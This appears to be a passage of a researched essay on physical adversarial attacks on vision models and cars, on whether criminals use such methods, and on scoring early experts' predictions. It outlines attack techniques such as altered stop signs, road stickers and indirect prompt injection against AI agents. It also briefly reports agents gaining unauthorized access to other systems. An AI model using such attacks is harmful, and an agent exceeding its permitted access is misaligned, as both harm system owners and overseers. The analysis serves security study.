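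Two months later three of the four (Lu, Sibai and Fabry) did so themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, which presented obviously altered stop signs that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) noted in *ShapeShifter* that the attack needed what its inventors called "extreme patterns" to work consistently, and that the sign stood out so little from its background in the tests that even people would have had trouble seeing it.

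The stop-sign researchers also turned to detectors that December, and published the full method the next year. YOLO v2 divides a picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, so the attacker has to suppress the stop sign in 1,805 boxes at once. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, did this by minimizing the largest value among them:

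J(x) = max over all cells s and boxes b of P(s, b, "stop sign")

If the largest probability is below the detector's threshold, all the others are too, and the detector reports no stop sign. The researchers filmed a full-size poster and a pair of stickers, starting 30 feet from the sign. They had computed both to fool YOLO v2, and they also ran the videos through Faster R-CNN to see whether the attack transferred. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

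| Attack | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

These shares include any frames in which the detector would have missed an ordinary sign. Still, a majority vote over all the frames would have failed outdoors against both attacks on YOLO v2, but worked against both attacks on Faster R-CNN, which the researchers had not used to compute the patterns.

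*ShapeShifter* had a better control, a real stop sign next to each altered one. Chen, Cornelius and their coauthors made the altered signs by adapting expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN, whose parameters they knew. They then drove toward each pair from about 200 feet away, at 5 to 15 miles per hour. The detector found the real sign in every frame of all three videos, but it recognized the altered signs as stop signs in only one of 1,217 frames. In most frames it detected nothing where the altered sign stood, though it classified one altered sign as a person in 190 frames and another as a sports ball in 160.

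The October paper had acknowledged that a pattern might fool a detector "just occasionally", when viewed under the right circumstances. But about six months later, the detector in *ShapeShifter* was correct in only one of 1,217 frames.

Still, some of the obstacles the skeptics cited were real, including box position. In early experiments, Eykholt and his coauthors found that their patterns stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the picture. They solved the problem by placing and rotating the sign at random during the calculation, which is the same averaging trick. They thought the detector's view of the surroundings probably caused the trouble, so the skeptics may have been right about context as well.

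Close cropping mattered less. When the stop-sign researchers cropped their pictures at random instead of by hand, one classifier still made the intended error 70% of the time and an error of some kind 90% of the time. The other classifier's rates were 60% and 100%.

The skeptics were also right that faint patterns get lost. *ShapeShifter* included a weaker, less conspicuous version of each sign. In photographs from 15 indoor positions, the weaker signs fooled the detector 13% to 53% of the time and the stronger ones 73% to 93%. People would probably notice the stronger patterns, though they would still recognize a stop sign. None of these experiments hid a road sign from a detector with changes too small to see, the kind that had made digital adversarial examples famous.

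Knowing the model mattered more for physical signs than it had for digital pictures. Chen, Cornelius and their coauthors tested seven other detectors on photographs of their altered stop signs. The original detector had not once recognized the sign that worked best on the road, but six of the other seven found it in all 15 photographs. The sign designed to be detected as a person fooled some detectors more often, including one that found the stop sign in only 1 of 15 photographs. An attacker can't count on a sign working against a commercial car, whose software is secret.

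### Road signs and commercial cars

The first large test of these attacks on commercial cars came more than seven years after the first stop-sign experiments. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars of recent model years. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which models they tested, but all four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognized stop signs, two recognized speed limit signs and one recognized both, so there were five functions to attack.

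The researchers chose the three published attacks that had succeeded in hiding signs from models other than the ones used to build them. One was the 2018 detector attack by Eykholt and colleagues. The researchers prepared each attack on two surrogate models, which gave six patterns for each type of sign and 30 combinations across the five functions. For each combination, they drove past the sign three times at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a parking garage on sunny afternoons.

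Two of the 30 worked, and both did so in all three runs. In the other 28, the car displayed the sign correctly every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transferred attacks in the three original papers.

The original rates did not predict which attack would work. The paper with the highest rate, 89.8%, had also reported fooling a commercial car, but its attack failed in all ten of its combinations. The attack by Eykholt and colleagues had the lowest rate (the 18.9% in the table above) but produced one of the two successes. None of the three teams had published its code, so Wang and his coauthors rebuilt the attacks. On the surrogate models, the rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the originals or better.

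Comparing 6.67% with 51.6% is somewhat unfair to the attacks, because the figures measure different things. The original papers counted the share of video frames in which an attack worked. Wang and his coauthors checked whether the driver saw the sign on the dashboard when it mattered. They found that hiding a sign is much harder by this measure, because of how the cars store signs they have detected.

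They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, covered it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted on the sign. They had stored its type and location and kept both until they passed it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at *every* moment when the car could detect it. Suppose there are ten such moments, and that the attack works 90% of the time at each, independently of the others. It then hides the sign from the car with probability

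0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If moments were independent, an attack that works half of the time at each moment would succeed in about one in a thousand drives. In practice, a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next, so the real drop in success is smaller, though it can still be very large. When the researchers recalculated earlier results with sign memory included, the success rates of some attacks fell from between about 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

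This is a stricter form of the argument Lu and his coauthors made in July 2017. They were thinking of a majority vote, which an attack can beat by working most of the time, whereas a system with sign memory needs only one correct detection to defeat the attack.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The car without memory kept nothing after a sign disappeared, yet none of the six patterns hid a stop sign from it. Both successful attacks were against a car with memory. Wang and his coauthors couldn't look inside the cars, so they could only guess at the other causes. The models in the cars may have been too different from the surrogates.

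In 2017 Tarek El-Gaaly of Voyage expected context and several kinds of sensor to protect cars. The test gives little support to that explanation. The signs stood on a garage roof, so they could not have been on any map the cars used. For 12 of the 13 brands known to offer camera-based sign recognition, including all those tested, the researchers found nothing in the manuals or on the websites to suggest that the cars checked the camera against any other source. However, El-Gaaly was talking about self-driving cars, and the test used ordinary cars with driver assistance.

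The low average could also give a false sense of safety, because failures against other cars don't matter to someone who wants to attack the vulnerable model. That person could try all six patterns on a rented car of that model, keep the two that worked and expect them to work again. The slow driving may also have helped the cars by giving them more chances to detect the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 meters to a sign at 5 miles per hour, but less than 4 seconds at 30.

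The results also provide little evidence about attackers with better information, because all the patterns came from surrogates and nobody adjusted them after seeing how a car reacted. The researchers estimated that their findings apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, although the researchers tested one model from each of four.

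### False signs and false lanes

Sign memory makes it *easier* to show a car something that isn't there. A car that stores each detection needs to make only one mistake. In the example with ten moments, a false sign that works just 10% of the time at each would appear on the dashboard with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Wang and his coauthors found the same pattern when they applied their new measure to a published pair of attacks. Hiding a sign looked easier than faking one by the old frame count, but with memory included, faking a sign was two to five times as likely to succeed as hiding one. They tested only research models and did not try fake signs on the four cars. Most research on road signs has studied how to hide them, though a vandal can get the same result by knocking a sign over.

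An earlier experiment on a Tesla fits this account, though it involved lanes rather than signs. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reported that three inconspicuous stickers on the road made a car on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, move into the lane for oncoming traffic. According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, the team had first concluded that lane recognition "has good robustness." Tesla had presumably trained the system on many worn and broken lane markings, but a system that recognizes faint markings may also recognize false ones.

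The attack worked on a finished product on sale to the public, and it changed where the car went. The attackers were not typical outsiders, though, because they had also broken into the Autopilot software of a Model S and could steer the car with a wireless gamepad.

The same team turned on the car's automatic wipers by showing its camera an image. In a statement quoted by Electrek, Tesla replied that the researchers had put a television directly in front of the windshield, which was "not a real-world situation that drivers would face." That objection is reasonable for the wiper test but doesn't apply to stickers on a road. Tesla fixed the flaw that had let the team take over the steering. It called the adversarial attack unrealistic, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic*.

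Later research on lane centering is less reassuring. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes how Sato and colleagues used patches on the road surface to make automated lane-centering systems steer out of their lane before a driver could react.

The same paper also cites contrary evidence from an earlier study, in which Wang and colleagues tested attacks on a complete driving system. Some attacks that made the detector miss more than 70% of objects had no effect on how the car drove. The rest of the system can make up for many missed detections because it follows objects from frame to frame and plans ahead. In 2018, Eykholt and his coauthors had attacked only the detector, which left open whether such attacks would change how a car drove.

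Researchers now also attack models that drive the car directly from camera images. *Beyond Crash* (2026) presents an attack meant to steer a car along a route the attacker chooses while it appears to drive normally. This is much harder than making the car miss a sign. The physical tests used a Donkey Car, a small model car with one camera and a hobbyist computer, on two indoor tracks. The researchers picked the driving software themselves, so a commercial car with secret software remains a harder target.

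## Have real attackers used these methods?

Criminals regularly get spam, malware and pirated video past automatic filters, but there is very little evidence that they do it with gradients, surrogate models or long series of queries. The known cases mostly involve guesswork, old tricks, or fraud that doesn't depend on how the model works.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio fooled a classifier with photographs of printouts. In 2016, after that work, Goodfellow wasn't aware of anyone using this kind of attack in the wild, according to Popular Science's *Researchers Have Successfully Tricked A.I. Into Seeing The Wrong Things*, but he thought researchers should start to consider it. He imagined a check that looks like $100 to a person but that a cash machine reads as $1,000.

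He was talking about changes computed to fool a model. If any deliberately misleading input counts, attacks were already routine. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out in July 2018 that spam was an example decades before anyone studied small perturbations. To evade detection, spammers misspelled suspicious words or put their text into pictures they made from scratch. Malware authors encrypted their programs and varied them at random. Companies often assumed that a motivated attacker could fool their statistical malware detectors.

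### Why compute a perturbation?

Gilmer and his coauthors, who included Goodfellow, criticized research on defenses. Well over fifty recent papers had used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. The researchers looked for a real product whose attackers would have to follow such rules, sorting attackers by how much freedom each had and seeking a realistic example of each kind.

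| What the attacker has to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Change a given input so that nobody can tell | No compelling example |
| Change a given input but keep its content | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Submit something that doesn't look suspicious | Entering a building despite a ban, past face recognition cameras and guards |
| Submit something that carries a certain content | Spam and malware |
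| Submit anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

An attacker may well prefer a change that is hard to notice, because it is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone discovers it. But an attacker who can't make one can usually make a visible change instead.

The stop sign was the most common example in the criticized papers. Designing stickers that make a car misread one takes effort and expertise, and the stickers may not work on a real car. An attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down requires no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and already happens. Carmakers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some over.

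Other popular examples had similar problems. Someone who wants to pass a guarded checkpoint as another person would do better with a disguise that also fools the guard than with glasses that fool only the camera. A driver who tricks a traffic camera into misreading a license plate only ensures that a person will look at the photograph. The researchers also rejected the check example, which Goodfellow himself had offered two years earlier. A bank would reverse the payment sooner if a teller saw that the check didn't match the amount, so ordinary forgery might be more attractive.

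They also showed that a defense against small changes helps little when the attacker doesn't need to be subtle. They took the best-defended classifier of handwritten digits at the time, trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and drew a line across each digit at a random angle. People could still read the digits. The attack used no knowledge of the model or its training data, and it found an error after a median of six queries.

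Gilmer and his coauthors found amateurs doing much the same with Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture contains a hot dog. People on Twitter posted pictures of things that had fooled it, including a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

The strength of the stop-sign argument depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants cars to miss a sign can knock it over, but that doesn't help someone who wants a car to detect a sign that isn't there, or who wants to fool a content filter thousands of times without anyone noticing. The researchers accepted that a realistic case for undetectable changes might still be found.

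Goodfellow also disagreed with his coauthors on one point in the paper itself. They argued that an attacker can submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, so a defense that makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs should be assumed to make it less secure. Goodfellow replied that the number of errors matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. The fast gradient sign method produces errors of this kind.

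### Looking for gradients in real attacks

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence on whether real attackers use these methods. They got the idea from a research seminar in July 2022, where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess." They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients.

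They then got data from a security company whose deep-learning model looks for phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the model could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, which went to human experts. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. They looked closely at a small subset of the rest and found tricks that people had known for decades. They have published screenshots of 100 of the evasive pages.

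This is good evidence that simple tricks still work on modern detectors. It is weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because a very good computed perturbation would have made the detector *confident* that the page was harmless, and the company would never have selected that page for the experts. In its conference slides, the team asked "Do real attackers compute gradients?" and answered "We cannot prove it (yet)."

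The slides also describe a 2021 contest that suggests why criminals might not use these methods. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector whose internals they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on what they knew about phishing. A criminal who pays for people's time might prefer the third-place team's approach.

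Academic researchers rarely measure how much money and work an attack takes. Apruzzese and his coauthors reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the work people had put in.

Large companies also make it difficult to send a long series of queries. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, which combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The system also doesn't respond instantly, so an attacker can't easily tell what effect a small change had.

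### Eight "real-world" attacks

The review *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* checked attacks that other people had described as real. Most came from ATLAS, a list kept by the American nonprofit MITRE. The reviewers dropped cases with no details from another source and cases in which people had worked entirely by hand, then added some well-known research, and ended up with eight cases.

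| Case | Who was responsible | What they had |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance's antivirus program accepted malicious files | Researchers, who told the company | The program, which they took apart |
| Someone copied a translation service for one pair of languages | Academics | The service's answers to their queries |
| A face recognition company exposed its code and training data | The company, through a badly configured server | Anyone could have had white-box access |
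| A sticker on a hat defeated face recognition | Academics | White-box access |
| Proofpoint's spam filter let messages through | Researchers, who told the company | Data that the filter added to emails, used to train a surrogate |
| A Chinese government tax system accepted false identities | Criminals | Stolen photographs and deepfakes |
| Bing copied Google's search results | Microsoft, according to Google; Microsoft denied it | Records of what people searched for |
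| A voice recognition system accepted the wrong speaker | Academics | White-box access |

Only the tax fraud was clearly a crime. The attackers used other people's photographs and made deepfakes (realistic fake video) that responded as a live person would. They invoiced the government under the stolen identities and collected $77 million. The review classes this as a black-box attack and mentions no optimization against the face recognition model. The attack fits the wide definition of an adversarial example, but it succeeded because the criminals looked like the right person, which would probably have fooled a human clerk too.

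The Proofpoint case is the closest to the research methods, since the people behind it used a surrogate model to attack a commercial product. But they reported the attack to the company, and the rest of Proofpoint's detection system still worked.

The reviewers found few malicious cases among the more technical attacks. They left out attacks done by hand, so their list can't be used to estimate how common guesswork is. The 2025 revision of the review still had eight cases.

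The reviewers give much the same explanation as Gilmer and his coauthors. An attacker with white-box access has usually broken into the company already and can do damage more easily in other ways. For example, someone who can secretly alter a patient's scan could just change the medical record. But the reviewers didn't expect this to last forever. If companies fix their ordinary security problems and leave their models undefended, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option.

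### What companies report

Public lists miss attacks that companies keep to themselves. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) therefore anonymously surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Some had experienced attacks on a model's inputs or training data, but respondents were more concerned about ordinary security problems, such as stolen computing resources and poor access control.

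These answers may be unreliable, because only 28.7% of the respondents said they knew about adversarial machine learning, and respondents tended to confuse attacks with ordinary failures. They may have reported some accidents as attacks and failed to recognize some real attacks.

In a larger survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 what outsiders could access in their systems. Only 4.1% described a system that gave outsiders what they would need for a white-box attack with altered inputs. For attacks that don't require the model itself, the figure was 34.6%.

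Just over half of the respondents either allowed outsiders no queries (36.5%) or set no limit (15.5%). Another 15.6% allowed fewer than 100, and 19.1% gave no answer. An attack that takes 1,000 queries would have been possible on about 24% of the systems. These figures measure only the opportunity to attack, and only through channels that the respondents knew about. Still, about a third of the systems were open to outsiders, so lack of access can't be the only reason so few attacks are known.

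*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected ones into a database of 32 AI security incidents. Many happened because organizations had not followed standard security and privacy advice.

### How common would attacks have to be?

Defenses such as adversarial training usually make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, so they are worth having only if attacks are common or expensive enough. The 2023 review of real-world cases includes a simple calculation of the break-even point. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Its error rate is then

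(1 − p)(1 − A) + p

Suppose also that the defended model handles attacks as well as it handles everything else, but that its accuracy is lower by z. Its error rate is 1 − A + z. The two are equal when

z = A × p

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the defense is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. The adversarial training that Bhagoji and his coauthors tested on small color photographs lowered accuracy by 13 points. Even if it had worked perfectly, attacks would have to make up about 14% of inputs to justify it. Gilmer and his coauthors reproduced a similar comparison for another defense, which would break even if attacks made up 7.1% of inputs.

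A company can justify giving up much more accuracy to defend a model if successful attacks do more damage than ordinary errors. If one successful attack does as much damage as ten ordinary errors, and attacks are still 1% of inputs, the company can give up as much as 8.7 points of accuracy. A bank may therefore have good reason to defend a model against rare attacks, while a company that sorts holiday photographs may not.

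### Phishing and planted instructions in 2025 and 2026

Phishing is still the easiest place to find attackers who get past modern defenses. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) examines messages that employees at five companies reported over ten months. All had passed every layer of the companies' security, and the paper describes sophisticated evasion as increasingly common. But a message can get past a company's security without fooling a model, since email security also uses fixed rules and lists of known bad addresses. Attackers also don't need inside access, because they can send many versions and see which ones get an answer.

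AI agents are a newer target for attackers. These programs, built on language models, carry out tasks with little supervision and may read emails, documents and web pages along the way. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. The attacker doesn't have to know the model's parameters or have an account on the victim's system. The instructions can be in ordinary language, so trial and error may be enough to find wording that works.

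*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists several security flaws in agents, including EchoLeak, Reprompt and a flaw in the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. All have entries in CVE, the standard public catalog of software flaws. An entry means that someone found a way to attack the product, but not that a criminal ever used it, so these flaws shouldn't count as malicious incidents.

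In September 2026, the same researchers wrote that there were still "relatively few documented operational incidents", although incidents involving agents were increasing. They wrote that attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, stolen passwords and tampering with software that their victims install, and that attacks optimized against a particular model were not yet in large-scale use. But for both claims they cited work by Apruzzese and Grosse from 2023 and 2024, which can't show what attackers did in 2026. They also mentioned recent incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorized access to other systems. The agents caused that harm themselves, so the incidents aren't evidence of how outsiders attack models.

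### A forecast nobody can score

Many warnings about adversarial examples gave no date by which to check them. For example, one paper quoted by Gilmer and his coauthors called small perturbations a "major security concern" in real applications. In 2019 the research firm Gartner made a more specific forecast, that 30% of all AI cyberattacks through 2022 would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples.

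Gartner's forecast has a number and a deadline, but it can't be scored because "AI cyberattacks" is ambiguous. The phrase might mean every attack on a system that contains AI, including those that begin with a stolen password. The surveys suggest that ordinary attacks were more common, but they don't give a percentage. If the phrase means only attacks aimed at the model itself, Gartner's three methods cover most of the known kinds, and 30% was probably far too low. It might also include attacks in which criminals use AI as a tool, which would change the total.

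Nobody has a reliable count under any of these definitions. The 2024 database had only 32 incidents, and they are not a random sample, because an incident gets into a database only if somebody notices and reports it. Even if they were a random sample, and 10 of them fitted Gartner's description, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 49%.

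## Which of the early judgments were right?

Most of the early judgments that an attack was technically infeasible turned out to be wrong, one of them within days. Judgments about whole products, and about what attackers would bother to do, have mostly held up. But there are only a few judgments of each kind, hardly anyone has tested some of the ones that held up, and whether several of them were right depends on how one reads a word such as "currently".

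Almost nobody quoted so far gave a date or a probability, so anyone scoring their statements has to supply both, and can easily do so unfairly.

### Turning a remark into a forecast

In an October 2017 paper, Lu and colleagues at the University of Illinois wrote that there was "no evidence as of writing" that a physical object could fool a detector. Judging whether they were right requires several decisions.

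One problem is choosing which words to score, because quoting only one passage largely decides the verdict. The paper's title says that detectors aren't "(currently)" fooled. The discussion gives "quite good reasons" why objects that fool detectors might not exist, then calls finding such objects, or proving that none exist, an important technical challenge.

The scorer also needs a test event that either happened or didn't. The event has to involve a physical object, such as a printed sign that a detector misses as a car drives toward it, because Lu and colleagues had already fooled a detector with digital images before their July paper appeared. They altered digital photographs of stop signs in many small steps, and the share of signs that the detector YOLO found fell from 30% to zero.

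Even then, the scorer must decide how well the sign has to work. Lu, Sibai and Fabry printed three altered stop signs for *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017). All three patterns reliably fooled the detector Faster R-CNN when pasted into videos, but two of them fooled it only occasionally when printed. The third, which had a much more extreme pattern, did better in print, though the researchers thought this might be partly because the sign was hard to see against a tree. A lenient scorer would count these results as the event, while a strict one would wait for the better-controlled *ShapeShifter* road tests of April 2018.

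The deadline matters as much. With a deadline of one month, the skeptics would have been judged right, but with a deadline of ten years, almost any claim that an attack is difficult would be judged wrong. A year seems reasonable for a paper about a fast-moving field.

The last decision is what probability to assign to the authors' judgment. Nobody can know what number they had in mind, so a fair reader can only give a range. Someone impressed by the list of obstacles might have put the chance of a demonstration within a year at 10%. Someone who gave more weight to the word "currently", and to the statement that detectors were not necessarily immune, might have said 50%.

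Reading "currently" as "never" is unfair, but reading it as a remark only about the past is too generous. No later event could count against such a remark, and people who build cars read these papers to learn what to expect.

The July paper is less careful than the October one. Its abstract limits the claim to "current constructions" of adversarial examples, but its introduction says that most frames recorded by an approaching car "will be correctly classified", however visible the changes to the sign are. That sentence does not include the word "currently", so a scorer need not read it as a claim about current attacks only.

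### What hindsight does to the record

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome, once it is known, as more predictable than it was. The skeptics of 2017 look careless now because averaging over many views seems like the obvious way to make an altered sign work from many positions.

Statements from the time help only partly in deciding which judgments were right. In December 2017, after making signs that fooled a detector, Lu and colleagues still called the existence of such examples "surprising". Athalye wrote in OpenAI's post that the researchers there had "suspected" a determined effort would produce robust adversarial examples, but he wrote this after such an effort had succeeded. Kurakin and his coauthors deserve more credit, because in 2016 they predicted in print that attacks would improve if they were designed to account for the camera.

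People also remember striking failures better than dull successes. They are more likely to remember that a paper called *NO Need to Worry* was answered five days later than that the stop-sign researchers warned that their stickers would probably not work on real cars, because nothing dramatic followed the warning.

Claims also become stronger as other people repeat them. OpenAI's post summed up the July paper as a claim that self-driving cars would be "hard to trick maliciously". Two years later, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* that some researchers had concluded that physical attacks "are not feasible". If they meant the Illinois group, this goes well beyond the group's claim, which left open whether better attacks could exist.

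### One sentence, several scores

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how far a stated probability was from what happened:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a certain but wrong forecast scores 1.

For the October statement, the event is a demonstration within a year that a physical object can fool a standard detector. By any reasonable standard, this happened. The December signs and *ShapeShifter* were both such demonstrations, and by July 2018 Eykholt and colleagues had also made YOLO v2 miss altered stop signs in most frames. So o is 1, and the middle column of the table applies.

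| Probability read into the statement | Score if the event happened | Score if it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 30% | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | 0.25 |

Someone who knows nothing can always say 50% and score 0.25. The statement did worse than that if it is read as 10% or 30%. If it is read as 50%, it did equally well, which is a weak result for a paper full of technical argument.

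The choice of event affects the score even more than the choice of probability. A reader could take the same paper to mean that nobody would fool a *commercial car* with an altered sign within a year. No such attack is known to have succeeded that year, so the right-hand column applies, and the 10% reading scores 0.01 instead of 0.81.

A single bad score also proves little about a forecaster. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten events a 10% chance each will see one of them happen. The forecaster scores 0.81 on that event and 0.01 on each of the other nine, for a very good average of 0.09. The October statement might have been the one miss in ten.

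The speed is harder to explain as bad luck. If a demonstration had a 30% chance of appearing within a year, spread evenly over the months, it had only about a 6% chance of appearing in the first two. But the chance was hardly spread evenly, since three of the paper's four authors produced a demonstration themselves and may already have been working on it.

### Eight judgments and what happened to them

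Work by Morgulis and colleagues in the car security unit of Harman International, a car parts supplier, bears on the claims about cars. They trained their own classifiers on German speed limit signs and used these classifiers to design altered signs in shades of gray, which could pass for wear or sun damage. They then tested the signs on a real car's sign-recognition system. They first guessed that fewer than 5% of the signs would work, because they didn't know the system's design or parameters and could see only its final answer. In July 2019 they reported that their signs could fool the car consistently in drive-by tests. They described this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

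A review of attacks on self-driving cars bears on Tarek El-Gaaly's argument that extra cameras and lidar would allow failsafes. In *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) examined 48 studies published between 2019 and 2025. Only a few studies attacked systems that combine several sensors, but some of those attacks succeeded. One used objects that disturb lidar, cameras and radar simultaneously, which gets past checks that compare the sensors. The reviewers also proposed a new attack that combines an infrared laser with false lidar signals, but they tested it only in simulation. They list limited real-world testing as one of the field's main gaps.

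The table applies the method above to eight judgments. The first four are about what is technically possible, and the other four are about finished systems and attackers' choices. The lag is the time between a judgment and the first event that counts against it.

| Who and when | Claim | Test event | Lag | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBTimes UK, undated, probably August 2017 | Hackers can't trick a car's vision "without understanding its algorithm" | Morgulis and colleagues fool a car without knowing its design, July 2019 | About 2 years | Wrong |
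| *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, November 2016 wording | "All existing" attacks need the model's internals or training data | An attack that needs neither, in the same paper | None | At best true of the past |
| Lu and colleagues, July 2017 | A car will misread an altered sign "only from a small range of distances" | Athalye fools a classifier at many scales and angles | 5 days | Wrong about what was possible |
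| Lu and colleagues, October 2017 | "No evidence as of writing" that a physical object can fool a detector | Lu and colleagues fool Faster R-CNN with a printed sign, December 2017 | About 2 months | True when written, a poor guide to the future |
| *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, April 2017 version | Sending many queries makes an attack "easy to detect" | A long attack on Google's image service runs to the end, December 2017 | 8 months | Open |
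| The stop-sign researchers, quoted by Morris, September 2017 | The attack "would most likely not work as-is" on self-driving cars | The same stickers fool a commercial self-driving car | No known case | Probably right |
| El-Gaaly, quoted by Autoblog (2017), August 2017 | Several cameras and lidar allow failsafes | An altered object fools all the sensors of a commercial car on the road | No known case | Open |
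| Gilmer and colleagues, July 2018 | No compelling case of an attacker who needs an undetectable change | A documented crime that needed one | None known after 8 years | Still stands |

IBTimes UK made the bluntest claim about access. It was already wrong about machine learning models in general when it appeared, since Liu and his coauthors had fooled Clarifai's service in 2016 without knowing its model. For cars, it was not shown to be wrong until 2019. Autoblog's version is harder to refute because it allowed that an attacker could instead approximate the model from its feedback. Morgulis and his coauthors trained their surrogate models on a public collection of signs rather than on the car's responses, but they did observe those responses when they tested their own signs.

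It is still unclear whether early experts were right that companies could detect attacks that need many queries. Ilyas and his coauthors sent Google roughly 20,000 queries for a single picture and Google didn't stop them, but it may not have been looking. A company that was looking could probably have noticed. Attacks that need only a few hundred queries don't refute the claim, because it was about attacks that need many.

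### Five days, two months, and years

OpenAI answered the claim about scale and angle in five days, and Athalye and Sutskever submitted a paper on the method a week later. But that answer concerned a classifier given pictures of a cat, while the July claim was about detectors in moving cars. The first printed signs came about five months after that claim, and *ShapeShifter* about nine months after it.

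The detector claim lasted about two months. Two teams reported successful attacks in December 2017, which makes a fluke less likely. One was the Illinois group. The other was the stop-sign researchers, who announced in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) that they had designed physical signs and stickers to fool YOLO.

An attack using an altered road sign first succeeded against a commercial car about 22 months after *Fortune* quoted the stop-sign researchers' caveat, and nobody has shown that such attacks work on commercial cars in general. Wang and colleagues list six earlier studies that used printed patches or posters to make research models miss real signs or detect false ones. Only two of those studies also tested a commercial car. Each tested one car model, and one study didn't name it. Wang and colleagues tested four car models themselves, and the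 two attacks that worked hid only stop signs. Altering speed limit signs with the same methods had no effect on the same car.

These lags depend not only on difficulty but also on how many people were trying and what a test requires. The OpenAI researchers needed a computer, a printer and a phone, and they may already have had most of the method ready when the July paper gave them a reason to publish it. A test on commercial cars requires cars, an empty stretch of road, and patience, because nobody outside the company can inspect the software.

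Publishing a claim that something is hard can also prompt people to disprove it. OpenAI named the July claim as the target of its post. Evtimov and colleagues, in the abstract of their stop-sign paper, posted the same month, start from recent findings that adversarial examples were "not very effective in the physical world". The Illinois group later overturned its own October finding. These rebuttals came quickly, and they might have taken longer if nobody had written the skeptical papers.

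### What separated the judgments that lasted?

The table seems to support the rule that claims about what is technically possible age worse than claims about whole systems and incentives. If statements about the past count as forecasts, all four technical claims have failed and none of the other four has. If four of the eight claims had failed at random, the chance that all four would be the technical ones is 1 in 70.

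That number is much weaker evidence than it looks. If "all existing attacks" counts as a true statement about the past, three technical claims failed and the chance rises to 7%. If "as of writing" is treated the same way, only two failed and the chance is 21%. The calculation also wrongly assumes that the claims are independent. Two come from the Illinois group, another two from a single paper, and most of the rest from the coverage of one set of stickers. Nor are the eight a random sample of what experts said in those years, since people still quote them partly because of what happened afterward.

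A larger sample of technical claims has a similar flaw. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defenses that three later papers had shown to be weaker than first reported. Each defense was in effect a claim that a model was hard to attack. But the researchers who broke the defenses chose which ones to attack, so the count doesn't give a failure rate.

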